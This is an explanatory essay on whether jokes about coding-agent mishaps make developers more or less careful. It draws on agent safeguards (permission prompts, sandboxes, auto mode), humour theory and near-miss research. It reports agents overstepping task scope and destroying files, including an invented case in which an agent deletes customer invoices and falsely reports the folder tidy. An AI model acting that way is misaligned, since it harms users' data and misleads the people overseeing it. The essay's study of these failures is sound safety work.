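# How comic framing of AI agent mishaps affects developers' risk practices

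## Coding agents, their safeguards and the jokes about their failures

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step software work by running commands, editing files and calling other tools. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Because these systems act on real files, their mistakes can destroy source code, family photographs or a company's database. People often retell such accidents as jokes. Comic framing means presenting a failure as funny, through a meme, a mock confession or a headline. Pet-like framing is a type of comic framing that presents the agent as an endearing subordinate, such as a puppy, a toddler or an eager intern.

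Jokes about agent failures could make developers more careless or more careful. Someone who laughs at a story about an agent emptying an inbox may dismiss it as harmless, or may check their own backups that evening. No known study varies the comic framing of an agent failure and then measures what developers do, so any answer has to rely on related evidence. Judging that evidence requires some knowledge of how agents work and what can stop them.

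### From instruction to changed file

A coding agent consists of a large language model, which reads and produces text but cannot read or change files by itself, and a harness, an ordinary program that does this for it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a minimal agent built for teaching, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. The harness sends the model the developer's instruction, some standing rules and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to list a folder or run the tests. The harness runs the tool on the developer's computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back, since the model retains nothing between requests. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

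The shell is the tool that matters most for accidents, since it lets an agent run almost any command the developer could type. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They point out that a session may run to hundreds of rounds, and that the commands carry the user's own privileges, so the agent can delete any folder the user can.

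A safeguard is any measure that limits, reveals or reverses what an agent does. One example is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks for the user's approval before it takes an action. Automatic approval is a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time, and it has several levels. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder without a prompt. A "bypass permissions" mode drops nearly all checks. In "auto" mode, now the usual starting mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user.

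A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model misunderstands its task. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. Under the defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands inside a version-controlled project folder without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

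Restricted credentials also act when the agent tries to execute a command. If its login or key lacks the necessary permission, the database or file system rejects the command. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI removes user-configured secrets before the agent starts work. A backup has to be made before an accident and is useful only afterwards.

### The test folder

Suppose a developer maintains a small bicycle shop's website on the same office computer that runs the live site. The project folder contains a subfolder of dummy files for testing. In March she needed somewhere to put customers' invoices in a hurry, so she set the live site to save them in that subfolder, meaning to move them later. In September, with the agent in a mode like "accept edits", she types "clean up the test folder" and goes for coffee. The agent lists the subfolder, finds 2,300 files with meaningless names and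 requests a command to delete them all, which the harness runs. The delete command prints nothing when it succeeds, and the agent reports that the folder is clean.

The case is invented but plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, including the honest mistake of treating a shared resource as test material.

Restricted credentials would have stopped the deletion. If the website had stored its invoices under its own account, and the agent's account had lacked permission to delete them, the operating system would have blocked the attempt. Anthropic also lets users write sandbox rules, and one that put the subfolder off limits would have worked too, but she would have had to remember that the invoices were there.

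A sandbox with default settings would not have protected the invoices, because it lets commands write inside the project folder, where the invoices were. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory, and it gives a similar warning about any container that leaves the project folder writable. The same sandbox would have saved the invoices if they had been elsewhere on the disk. Of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. A default sandbox is little help in the rest, which make up more than half.

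Claude Code's built-in undo would not have helped either, because it tracks changes made with the agent's editing tools but not those made by shell commands. Git, which most developers use to keep a project's history, could not have restored the customers' invoices because she had sensibly set it to ignore them. The previous night's backup, on a separate disk, would have restored all but that morning's invoices. Many people have no such disk. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% ended in total or partial permanent loss.

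It is harder to judge whether the permission prompt would have helped. It would have shown her a command to delete the contents of the test folder, which was roughly what she had just asked for, and she would have had to remember the invoices in the moment before clicking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 69.2% of practitioners said they were less likely to grant permission for deletion than for other actions. Users appear less cautious in practice, since *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they approve 97% of prompts. It also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one prompt in a session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to promote, and the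 testers were not working on their own files, so people may do better at their own desks. But the planted commands were more obviously dangerous than the one in the bicycle shop.

Auto mode might have caught the deletion, because by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. But her instruction named the folder, which the reviewing model may have treated as consent. When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions that the model had let through in an earlier test, they found that it had usually detected the danger but inferred more consent than the user had given. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach in that test.

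### Three ways to tell it

A plain incident report of the bicycle-shop deletion might read:

> On Tuesday at 14:10 a coding agent deleted 2,300 customer invoices. The live site had kept them in a test folder since March. The agent had write access to that folder, and automatic approval was on, so no prompt appeared. The nightly backup restored all but 41. We have moved the invoices and given the site its own account, which the agent cannot use.

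The developer could also make herself the butt of it:

> Asked the AI to clean up my test folder. Small detail: my test folder was production. It is now the cleanest production in Europe.

Or she could blame the dog:

> Left the puppy alone with the test folder for ten minutes. Came back to zero invoices and one very proud "All tidy!" Bad Biscuit. No treats.

| Version | Cause | Severity | Remedy |
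|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Keeps the misplaced invoices, the agent's access and the missing prompt | Keeps the number deleted and the number lost for good | Keeps both repairs |
| Joke at the user's expense | Keeps the misplaced files; drops the access and the approval setting | Keeps the fact that live files went; drops what they were, how many, and the recovery | Drops it; the reader may infer "be less silly" |
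| Naughty pet | Keeps the agent's false all-clear; drops the misplaced files, the access and the setting | Keeps the invoices; drops the count, the backup and the permanent loss | Drops it; the reader may infer "keep an eye on the puppy" |

The self-mocking joke is more accurate than it looks, because confusing test files with live ones was part of the cause. The pet version explains the cause least accurately, since it blames the agent's temperament and leaves out the settings. Still, the puppy comparison suggests restricting the agent's access, much as owners put shoes on a high shelf and shut the kitchen door. Jokes also don't have to omit the details, since a meme can include the exact command and a link to the full report. These three texts only illustrate what a framing can leave out. Evidence is needed to show how much real jokes leave out and whether readers notice.

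### One user's slip, or a systematic risk

A systematic risk arises from how agents are built, given access and deployed, so it recurs across users, however careful any one of them is. In the bicycle shop accident, the developer made a mistake by putting invoices in a test folder. But any other user with the same setup would also face the risks of an agent that deletes files on a vague instruction, a mode that approves deletions without the user seeing them, and an undo function that does not cover shell commands. A rough test is to ask which parts of the accident could still happen to a careful user.

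The public record suggests that much would remain. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports covering 13 harnesses. The model was a cause in 168 reports and the limits of the harness in 218, with many reports counted under both. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reviews 16,586 issues that users filed on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and confirms 547 as safety problems. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents with AI agents of all kinds by root cause. Instructions planted by attackers account for the largest group, but 79 incidents needed no attacker. In those, the agent had unchecked authority, left the scope of its task or acted on the wrong target. The bicycle shop case could fall under any of those three.

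These collections show the same kinds of failure across different users and products, which is enough to call the risk systematic. None of them measures how often agents fail, because people report dramatic or well-documented incidents and nobody counts the uneventful sessions.

The 30 episodes reconstructed in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) make it less convincing to blame agent mishaps on careless users. In each episode, an agent or a control over it behaved differently from what the user expected. In 17 of them, the control worked as built, but the user had no way to see what it covered. In three, a user correctly understood a hard control, meaning one enforced by code, and it failed anyway. Yan also finds that users tend to treat sandbox rules, which code enforces, and written instructions, which the model may or may not follow, as the same boundary. A joke about someone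 who "forgot to tell the AI not to delete things" repeats this confusion by implying that a written instruction would have reliably prevented the deletion.

### Four links from a joke to a changed setting

For a joke to alter how safely developers work, several things have to happen in turn, and evidence can test each of them separately.

Developers can learn from the bicycle shop incident only if they hear about it, and a post about Biscuit may well reach more people than a post-mortem. A study could test this by comparing how widely comic and plain accounts of the same incident spread. Ideally, it would also check whether the extra readers use agents.

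Trivialisation occurs when people judge a problem, such as a coding agent's failure, to be less serious because it was presented humorously. An experiment can measure this directly by showing randomly assigned groups different versions of the same event and asking them to rate its seriousness.

Readers also settle on somebody or something to blame. A reader who blames the developer may conclude that it could never happen to them. One who blames the agent, as in jokes that cast it as a puppy, may wait for a better model. One who blames the agent's access and the approval setting has something they could change today. Whom or what a reader blames is separate from how serious they think the failure is, so a person may find the loss of 2,300 invoices appalling and still put it down to one fool.

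The last link is what people change in their own setup. It matters most for safety, and the earlier links do not guarantee it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one time cannot show that hearing of incidents makes anyone careless, but this one suggests that awareness should not be taken as evidence of caution.

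A joke can also reach more developers than a plain report but persuade a smaller share of them. Say a plain report reaches 1,000 developers and leads 5% of them to set up a backup, which makes 50. A joke that reaches 50,000 and persuades only 0.5% produces 250. The joke then does more good overall, unless it also leads some of the other 49,750 to relax precautions they already had. The kind of change matters too. Given how people answer permission prompts, a reader who responds to Biscuit by switching them back on probably reduces their risk less than one who moves the invoices.

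## Theories of how laughter could change caution

Psychologists and philosophers explain laughter in several ways, and each explanation implies something different about how a developer will act after reading about Biscuit. Depending on the theory, the joke could make the accident look harmless, bring her a story she would otherwise have missed, or leave her feeling too clever to be at risk. Nobody devised these theories for software, so applying them to coding agents takes some inference.

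### Wrong, yet acceptable

According to benign violation theory, people find something funny when it seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) defines a violation broadly, as anything a person perceives as a threat to their well-being, their identity or their beliefs about how things should be. A violation is benign if it also seems harmless, normal or unserious. Tickling is a standard example because it is an attack that does no harm. Tickling by a stranger on a train is alarming rather than funny because it does not seem benign.

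The bicycle-shop deletion was an obvious violation, since the agent destroyed 2,300 invoices and announced that all was tidy. To be funny, a post about it also has to make the deletion seem benign. Comparing the agent to a puppy does this, because puppies make messes and their owners forgive them. The existence of a backup helps too. If the shop had gone bankrupt, most readers would find the same post grim.

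People normally complain to let others know that something needs fixing. To make a complaint funny, they have to present the problem as in some way acceptable, which listeners take as a sign that it is less serious. Listeners then see less need to fix it, so humor could make them less cautious. McGraw and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that funny complaints would bring the complainer less redress and less sympathy than plain ones, and their experiments supported the prediction.

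The step from redress to safeguards is weaker. A company gives redress to the person complaining, so it might reasonably relax when that person sounds cheerful. A safeguard protects the reader. Whether the shop's developer has got over losing 41 invoices has no bearing on whether anyone else has a backup, and a reader who recognises this could laugh and still check. The prediction holds only if the developer's recovery makes readers less worried about the risk to themselves. That may well happen, but the theory does not establish it.

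The theory also allows for the opposite effect. Warren, Barsky and McGraw write in *Humor, Comedy, and Consumer Behavior* that humour can make a threatening situation seem acceptable, but can also make an apparently normal one seem wrong. The effect presumably depends on how worried the reader already is. A developer who worries about her agent's access may find Biscuit comforting. For a developer who has run his agent for months with automatic approval on and never thought about it, "my test folder was production" may be the first hint of a problem. If jokes have both effects, they could do some good, since complacent developers probably have fewer safeguards.

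McGraw and colleagues similarly predicted that making praise funny would make it seem more negative, because a joke needs something wrong in it. For example, the review "Biscuit did a fortnight's work overnight and only ate one database" praises the agent highly but also warns that it can destroy data. A developer who would never open a post-mortem might read this review while deciding which agent to buy.

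Amusement can also spill over into unrelated decisions. Warren and colleagues give the example of a dieter who hears a funny story on a date, after which breaking the diet seems harmless. Similarly, a developer might approve a risky command because a joke has just put her in a good mood. A joke on any subject would do this as well as one about agents, so this spillover is a poor explanation for any lasting change in how people configure their tools.

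### Attention, defensiveness and owning up

The same researchers also describe benefits of humour. People notice funny material, remember it and pass it on, so McGraw and colleagues expected funny complaints to warn others better than plain ones. But Warren and colleagues say some of humour's benefits come with drawbacks. People remember the funny content better but the unfunny content around it worse. An amused audience is less critical, but it also finds the message less important.

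When a report jokes about an agent accident, how well readers remember the remedy depends on where the writer puts it. A reader might remember Biscuit for years but forget within hours that the fix was to give the website its own account. If the remedy comes in a sober last paragraph after the joke, readers may remember it less well than they would from a plain report. Putting it in the punchline ("Biscuit now has his own account, and it can't reach the invoices") should make it more memorable, because the remedy is then part of what's funny.

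Humour also makes criticism easier to accept. A developer who reads that nobody should give an agent write access to customer records may start listing reasons why her case is different. A joke gives her less to argue with, and working it out takes some of the attention she would need for arguing. This helps bad advice as much as good. She could just as easily accept a joke's implication that a written "do not delete anything" would have saved the files.

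Jokes may also make developers more willing to disclose failures. McGraw and colleagues expected people who complain humorously to make a better impression than those who complain plainly, which matters to someone with an embarrassing story. The bicycle-shop developer might never publish an incident report about her test folder, especially where customers could read it, but she might well post the joke. Comparing her joke with a plain report of the same accident would then understate its value, because without the joke she would have said nothing. It is hard to find out how often this happens because researchers can't easily count accidents that nobody mentions.

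### Laughing at somebody, and laughing it off

Superiority theory has roots in Plato and Aristotle. It holds that people laugh because they suddenly feel superior to someone. Thomas Hobbes, its best-known modern proponent, called this feeling "sudden glory" and said it comes from comparing ourselves with other people's weaknesses or with our own past ones.

The theory suggests a simple way that laughing at agent mishaps could make developers careless. A reader laughs at someone who kept invoices in a test folder, feels that he would never do the same, and concludes that he is safe. *Playing with fire*, a study of fire prevention that uses virtual reality, describes "unrealistic optimism", the belief that bad things happen to other people, as a common barrier to taking precautions. Laughing at a careless user could strengthen that belief. But the reader would not be safe from systematic risks,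 which tidy people face too.

Losing the optimism may not be enough to make developers take precautions either. *Playing with fire* cites research in which people who had lived through a flood felt more vulnerable than others and intended to do more to limit the damage next time, such as tying up the curtains. But they were no keener on preventive measures such as sandbags, possibly because they thought sandbags less effective. A developer who accepts that an agent mishap could happen to her may likewise do nothing if she believes only a better model would help.

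The effect of a joke on caution depends largely on its target. Readers who feel superior to a bumbling agent may think they can prevent mishaps by watching it closely, but this may not protect them, because people readily approve permission prompts. Jokes about the vendor may put pressure on the company, but they leave readers' confidence in their own set-ups unchanged. Developers also joke about themselves, which fits Hobbes's view that people can laugh at their own former weaknesses. A developer who laughs at her past carelessness after moving her invoices out of the agent's reach has already changed her behaviour, but her readers won't know that unless she mentions it.

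Relief theory, which Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud developed in different forms, treats laughter as a release of nervous tension. On this view, developers joke about deleted databases because deleted databases frighten them. The relief could make them less careful or more careful, depending on how the fear affected them. If the fear was about to push someone into setting up a backup, laughing may remove the motive. But fear also makes people avoid a subject, and a developer who dreads finding out that her backups don't work may check them only once she can joke about it. The theory predicts that the jokes will come mostly from people whom the accident frightened, and soon after it, but it is less clear about what those people do afterwards.

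### When the data came back

Many agent failures are funny because somebody found a backup or the deleted folder turned out to be a copy. Such events are near misses, meaning they could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or late rescue. Research on near misses, which did not study humour, suggests that a happy ending alone can make people careless.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants gave the manager with the near miss about the same rating as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who failed.

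Their second set of studies tested what people do with such information. In one experiment, participants ran a planetary rover day by day. Everyone received data on failures, and one group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen gave figures for a rover experiment of this kind. Participants faced an approaching sandstorm with a 40% chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. Three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

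Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk, the statistical probability of failure, from felt risk, and found that near misses mainly reduced felt risk. Participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds. If this carries over to agents, quoting failure rates to a developer who has just enjoyed a story with a happy ending may do little, since she may accept the number and still feel safe.

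Expertise does not seem to prevent this. A later paper by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin studied floods and hurricanes. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both members of the public and professional risk experts chose less flood insurance after a near miss, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate.

But feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that safety professionals usually have a rough idea of how many near misses occur for each accident, so another near miss reminds them of a known danger. Most people don't know that ratio, so for them each near miss is evidence that such events usually end well.

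Suppose a developer treats every possible share of wrongful deletions that end in permanent loss, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, so her starting estimate is 50%. She then hears of *n* deletions, of which *k* ended in permanent loss. The standard rule for updating gives a new estimate of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten stories in which the data came back, her estimate falls from 50% to 1/12, or about 8%.

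A developer who learns about agents from jokes may reason soundly from a biased sample. If benign violation theory is right, stories with a happy ending are easier to make funny, so she will hear too many of them. The comparable figure from Zhong and colleagues' reports was 40%. Those reports lean towards dramatic cases, but the gap shows how a sensible reader could become overconfident without misjudging any single joke.

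Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, argue that the effect depends on interpretation. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern appeared among people with different levels of expertise, in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. *Close encounters*, Dillon's account of the research, calls the first interpretation a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one, and says that the story accompanying the facts can influence which interpretation people adopt.

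Schneier (2015) shared the 2012 paper with readers of his security blog in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. One reader gave the example of a network team asking for money. The team could report that attackers had probed the network 10,000 times and never broken in, or it could report the 10,000 probes and warn that the attackers would eventually find a weakness, if they hadn't already.

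The bicycle shop story can also be told as either a resilient or a vulnerable near miss, and both versions can be funny. The resilient version is "Biscuit ate the invoices, but Grandma had copies", and the vulnerable one is "Our disaster recovery plan turned out to be one dusty disk and a prayer". So comic framing does not settle which lesson readers draw, although a pet-like framing probably favours the resilient one, since a forgiven puppy suggests that all is well.

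It is unclear how much the more worrying version increases caution. Sandman reads the research as showing that people who hear of a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear of no near miss. On that reading, telling people "we almost lost everything" removes the false comfort but adds little caution. He makes an exception for very vivid and frightening cases.

In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 people played for real money. In each of 18 rounds, uninsured participants lost 18 currency units if an 18-field wheel stopped on the black field. Stopping next to black counted as a near-loss. Near-losses made no significant difference when participants valued insurance without having to outguess other traders. When they traded it in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss, perhaps because they expected others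 to. They raised their bids by about a quarter of a unit, on bids that averaged a little over two.

Heinrich and colleagues fairly criticize the earlier studies for relying on hypothetical scenarios, though Dillon and Tinsley did offer students payoffs in the rover experiment. The wheel is also a poor model of a coding agent. Everyone could see that the chance of loss was 1 in 18, so a near-loss gave them no new information about the risk. Developers have no such figure, so near misses could mislead them much more easily.

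*Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013), the closest of these studies to software, varied whether respondents had already had a near miss and whether the choices were worded as gains or losses. It also found more caution, as a near miss made people significantly more likely to choose the safer response when the choices were worded as gains. Evidence from farming is mixed as well. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of Irish agricultural students, cites some research in which close calls made farmers more careful and other research in which close calls made them feel more in control.

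Part of the explanation may be that people differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how far a person tends to read near misses as warnings. Scores predicted how respondents reacted to a disaster scenario. An experiment on jokes about agent mishaps could therefore find no average effect if the jokes reassured some readers and alarmed others.

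### How a fault becomes normal

Most near-miss experiments look at one person making a few decisions, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how repeated near misses affected an organisation over several years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she examined how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage. When engineers found some after a flight in 1981, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. They made similar decisions as later flights brought more damage, and they came to regard more of it as normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

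Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. By her account, the engineers followed the procedures for reviewing risk, and the procedures kept producing the same answer.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies increasingly treat language model output as dependable, although it is unpredictable and attackers can manipulate it, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison applied the argument to running coding agents without approval prompts, suggesting that each session that ends well makes people more comfortable with the next. Both argue by analogy, and neither measured whether developers' standards had slipped.

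Jokes could speed up this process by turning a fault into a character trait. The first time an agent reports success after deleting the wrong files, a team may stop work and investigate. By the fifth time, somebody posts a picture of a puppy as a joke and everyone carries on, because they now see the mistake as part of the agent's character. Still, the engineers Vaughan studied normalised the O-ring damage through sober technical reviews, without jokes. A team that writes careful incident reports but changes nothing could also come to accept a fault as normal.

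Leaders' actions may matter more than tone. In BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen reports that NASA catalogued near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the projects. The shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched during a period when NASA staff reported few near misses. A team leader who laughs at the puppy picture can still show that safety matters by then asking who will restrict the agent's access.

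### Reach and action

A simple product captures the trade-off between a joke's wider reach and its weaker persuasion:

**people who adopt a safeguard = readers reached × share of readers who act**

The figures below are invented. The joke triples the reach of the plain report and halves the share of readers who act.

| Version (invented figures) | Readers reached | Share who act | People who adopt a safeguard |
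|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |
| Joke | 6,000 | 3% | 180 |

The joke leads to 60 more adopters, even though its average reader is half as likely to act. A joke leads to more adopters than the plain version when the ratio of their reach, multiplied by the ratio of the shares of readers who act, is greater than 1. Here the joke reaches three times as many readers and half the share act, so the product is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

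The joke's advantage could easily disappear. Suppose every reader of the plain report uses a coding agent, but only half of the joke's 4,000 additional readers do. The joke then reaches 4,000 people who could act, and 3% of them is 120, the same number as for the report. The formula also leaves out readers who become less careful. If 1% of the joke's 6,000 readers drop a safeguard, that is 60 people, enough to cancel the joke's original advantage.

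The joke could have lowered the share of readers who acted without making anybody careless. Perhaps the 2,000 people who would have read the plain report act at the same 6% rate when they read the joke, which gives 120 adopters. The other 4,000 are more casual readers, and 1.5% of them act, which gives 60 more. The total is 180 out of 6,000, the 3% in the table, even though the humour has not made anybody take the accident less seriously. Counting clicks and changed settings after two real posts cannot distinguish this effect of a broader audience from trivialisation. Randomly assigning readers to one version or the other can, but it does not measure reach.

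### Telling the theories apart

The explanations from benign violation theory and near-miss research are especially hard to tell apart, because recovered data makes a story both funnier and more reassuring. An experiment could separate them with four versions of one accident, told plainly or comically and ending with the data recovered or permanently lost. Reduced caution after both comic versions would show that humour is responsible, while reduced caution after both versions with recovered data would show that the recovery is responsible.

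| Theory | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign violation | Readers assigned a comic version rate the same loss as less serious and change fewer settings | Readers find the comic version funnier but judge the loss and act just as they do after the plain one |
| Attention and sharing | Jokes reach more agent users, who can later recall the cause and the remedy | The additional readers don't use agents, or remember only the punchline |
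| Lower defensiveness and easier admission | Developers joke about mistakes they would not otherwise disclose, and readers raise fewer objections to the advice | Jokes only retell accidents that somebody had already reported plainly |
| Superiority | Readers rate their own risk lower after a joke about a careless user than after one about the vendor | The target of the joke makes no difference |
| Relief | Those whom the accident frightened joke most, and feel calmer afterwards | People with nothing at stake joke just as much |
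| Near miss | Recovered data leads to fewer safeguards than permanent loss, in plain and comic versions alike | With the tone held constant, the outcome makes no difference |
| Normalisation of deviance | Teams loosen their rules step by step over months of harmless failures | Teams tighten their rules after a harmless failure and keep them tight |

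## Experiments on funny warnings and complaints

Researchers have tested some of these theories using restaurant complaints, road-safety adverts and a video about penicillin. People often enjoyed the funny versions more, and in some experiments they also took the problem less seriously.

### Complaining for laughs

McGraw and colleagues ran six studies of humorous complaints. They began with 330,071 Yelp reviews and found that 28% of the one- and two-star reviews had been marked as funny by at least one reader, compared with 20% of the four- and five-star ones. They then asked 202 Facebook users to copy out their latest complaint and explain why they had posted it. Of those who meant to be funny, 57% wanted to entertain and 6% wanted to warn others. Of those who were serious, 8% wanted to entertain and 27% wanted to warn others. If developers are similar, most jokes about agents come from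 people with no particular reason to mention a remedy.

When another 204 Facebook users rated their own posts, they rated funny complaints as less negative than serious ones (3.07 against 3.65 on a five-point scale) and funny praise as less positive than serious praise (4.28 against 4.66). These ratings fit benign violation theory, but people may simply choose milder problems to joke about.

In the third study, researchers randomly assigned 75 marketing students in Milan to post either a funny or a serious complaint on Facebook. After a day, the funny posts averaged 9.1 likes and the serious ones 5.6, though both kinds drew about the same number of comments. Students in Colorado who then read 64 of the posts remembered the funny ones better and were slightly more willing to share them (2.63 against 2.42 on a seven-point scale). Both scores are low, so most of these complaints would probably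 not have spread widely.

The fourth study examined redress by asking 105 online workers to imagine that they managed two restaurants and had received a complaint about each. Some read a joke comparing the steak to hockey pucks and a plain report of a hair in the pasta. The rest read a plain complaint about the steak and a joke about the hair. Other people had already judged the complaints in each pair to be about equally negative. Only 40% of the participants gave priority to the funny complaint, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. They rated the need to respond at 3.75 out of 7 for the funny complaints and 4.17 for the serious ones.

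The nearest equivalent in software is an engineer at an AI company deciding which of two bug reports to answer first. A user who reports a deletion as a funny story may wait longer for a fix, and so may everyone else with the same problem.

In the fifth study, 1,214 Facebook users imagined that a close friend had posted a complaint. Each of the 37 complaints had two versions, one ending with a laughing face and "#lol" and the other with an angry face and "#ugh". The laughing version got more likes but less concern. About 12% of people would have sent a private message to check on the friend after seeing the laughing version, compared with 16% for the angry version, and 4% would have expressed concern in a comment, compared with 9%.

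Readers found the version with a laughing face hardly funnier than the one with an angry face (2.97 against 2.82 on a five-point scale) but much more benign (3.96 against 3.18). A sign that the writer was joking apparently reduced concern even when the reader wasn't especially amused. A developer who adds a laughing face to an otherwise complete incident report might therefore make readers less concerned about the incident. But the angry face may have raised concern above what the words alone would have caused, so the laughing face's own effect was probably smaller than this difference.

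The last study used one-star Amazon reviews of sugar-free gummy bears, which can act as a laxative. The researchers had 334 people rate 46 reviews, each answering one question about all of them. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Funnier reviews had more "helpful" votes from Amazon users (0.46), but raters were less inclined to offer their writers compensation (−0.60) or sympathy (−0.42).

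Funnier reviews also gave raters a stronger impression that the product fell short of what buyers should expect (0.43). Raters could apparently laugh at the victim's misfortune, see little need to compensate him, and still think badly of the gummy bears. This is encouraging for jokes about agents, but the evidence has two weaknesses. People may click "helpful" because a review made them laugh, and the raters' scores for funniness and lack of seriousness were so closely related (0.93) that their effects can barely be separated statistically.

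A funny complaint can also get results by attracting public attention. When United Airlines refused to compensate the musician Dave Carroll for a damaged guitar, he posted a song called "United Breaks Guitars", which drew millions of views and caused a public relations disaster for the airline. McGraw and colleagues suggest that such attention may push an unresponsive company into fixing a problem. A single engineer might give a Biscuit story low priority, but her employer would find it harder to ignore once a million people had read it.

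Customers seem to react badly when a company jokes about its own failures. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* reports two studies in which a firm made fun of itself after letting a customer down. The jokes could make customers uncomfortable, which left them less forgiving and less willing to return. An AI company that posts its own puppy joke after a deletion may therefore make readers warier, but perhaps of the company rather than of how they have set up its product.

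### Drunk drivers and grizzly bears

Public service adverts are closer to the case of a developer reading about an agent, because they ask people to change their own behaviour. *Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) compared funny and serious adverts on the same subjects. One funny advert likened drunk driving to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear. Its serious counterpart showed a mother and child crying as police told them of the father's death. People who saw a funny advert judged the issue less important to solve than people who saw the serious version did.

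For their second study, the researchers worked with a non-profit organisation that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health. Its funny adverts prompted fewer people to look for health information than a non-funny version did. This result carries more weight than most in this field because the researchers measured behaviour, whereas most experiments measure what people think or intend, but looking for information is not the same as taking a precaution.

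Julie Schiro, one of the three researchers, tested the same twenty adverts again in *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (2016). She showed each of 491 people one advert and found no overall difference between the funny and non-funny ones. People who saw a funny advert rated the seriousness of the problem at 5.29 out of 7, and those who saw a non-funny one rated it at 5.32. Their intentions to do something about the problem were also about the same.

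People who rated a humorous advert below about 2.7 out of 7 for funniness liked it less than people typically liked the non-funny adverts, while those who rated it above about 4 liked it more. A joke that people don't find funny may therefore do worse than a plain warning.

Schiro's second study used posters against texting while driving, each showing a tombstone with the dead driver's last text message as the epitaph. The funny epitaphs included "#YOLO" ("you only live once"), and the serious ones included "Be there soon". Among 235 people, almost all of whom admitted to texting at the wheel at least occasionally, both kinds of poster produced an average seriousness rating of 5.66. But people found even the funny posters only mildly amusing (3.23 out of 7, against 2.29 for the serious ones), so this was a weak test of humour.

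### Holding liking constant

Schiro explains these results as two effects that cancel out. Humour makes a problem seem less serious, but it also makes people like the advert, and people who like an advert tend to take its message more seriously. To separate the two effects, she held liking constant, which means she estimated how funniness relates to seriousness among people who like their advert equally. A statistical model can make this comparison across all participants at once, without sorting them into groups.

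In the tombstone study, among people who liked their poster equally, each extra point of funniness was associated with a 0.08-point drop in judged seriousness. But each extra point of funniness was also associated with 0.28 more points of liking, and each point of liking with 0.41 more points of seriousness, so the indirect association through liking was 0.28 × 0.41, or about 0.11 points. Adding the two gives −0.08 + 0.11 = +0.03, which matches the overall relationship Schiro found and is too small to distinguish from zero.

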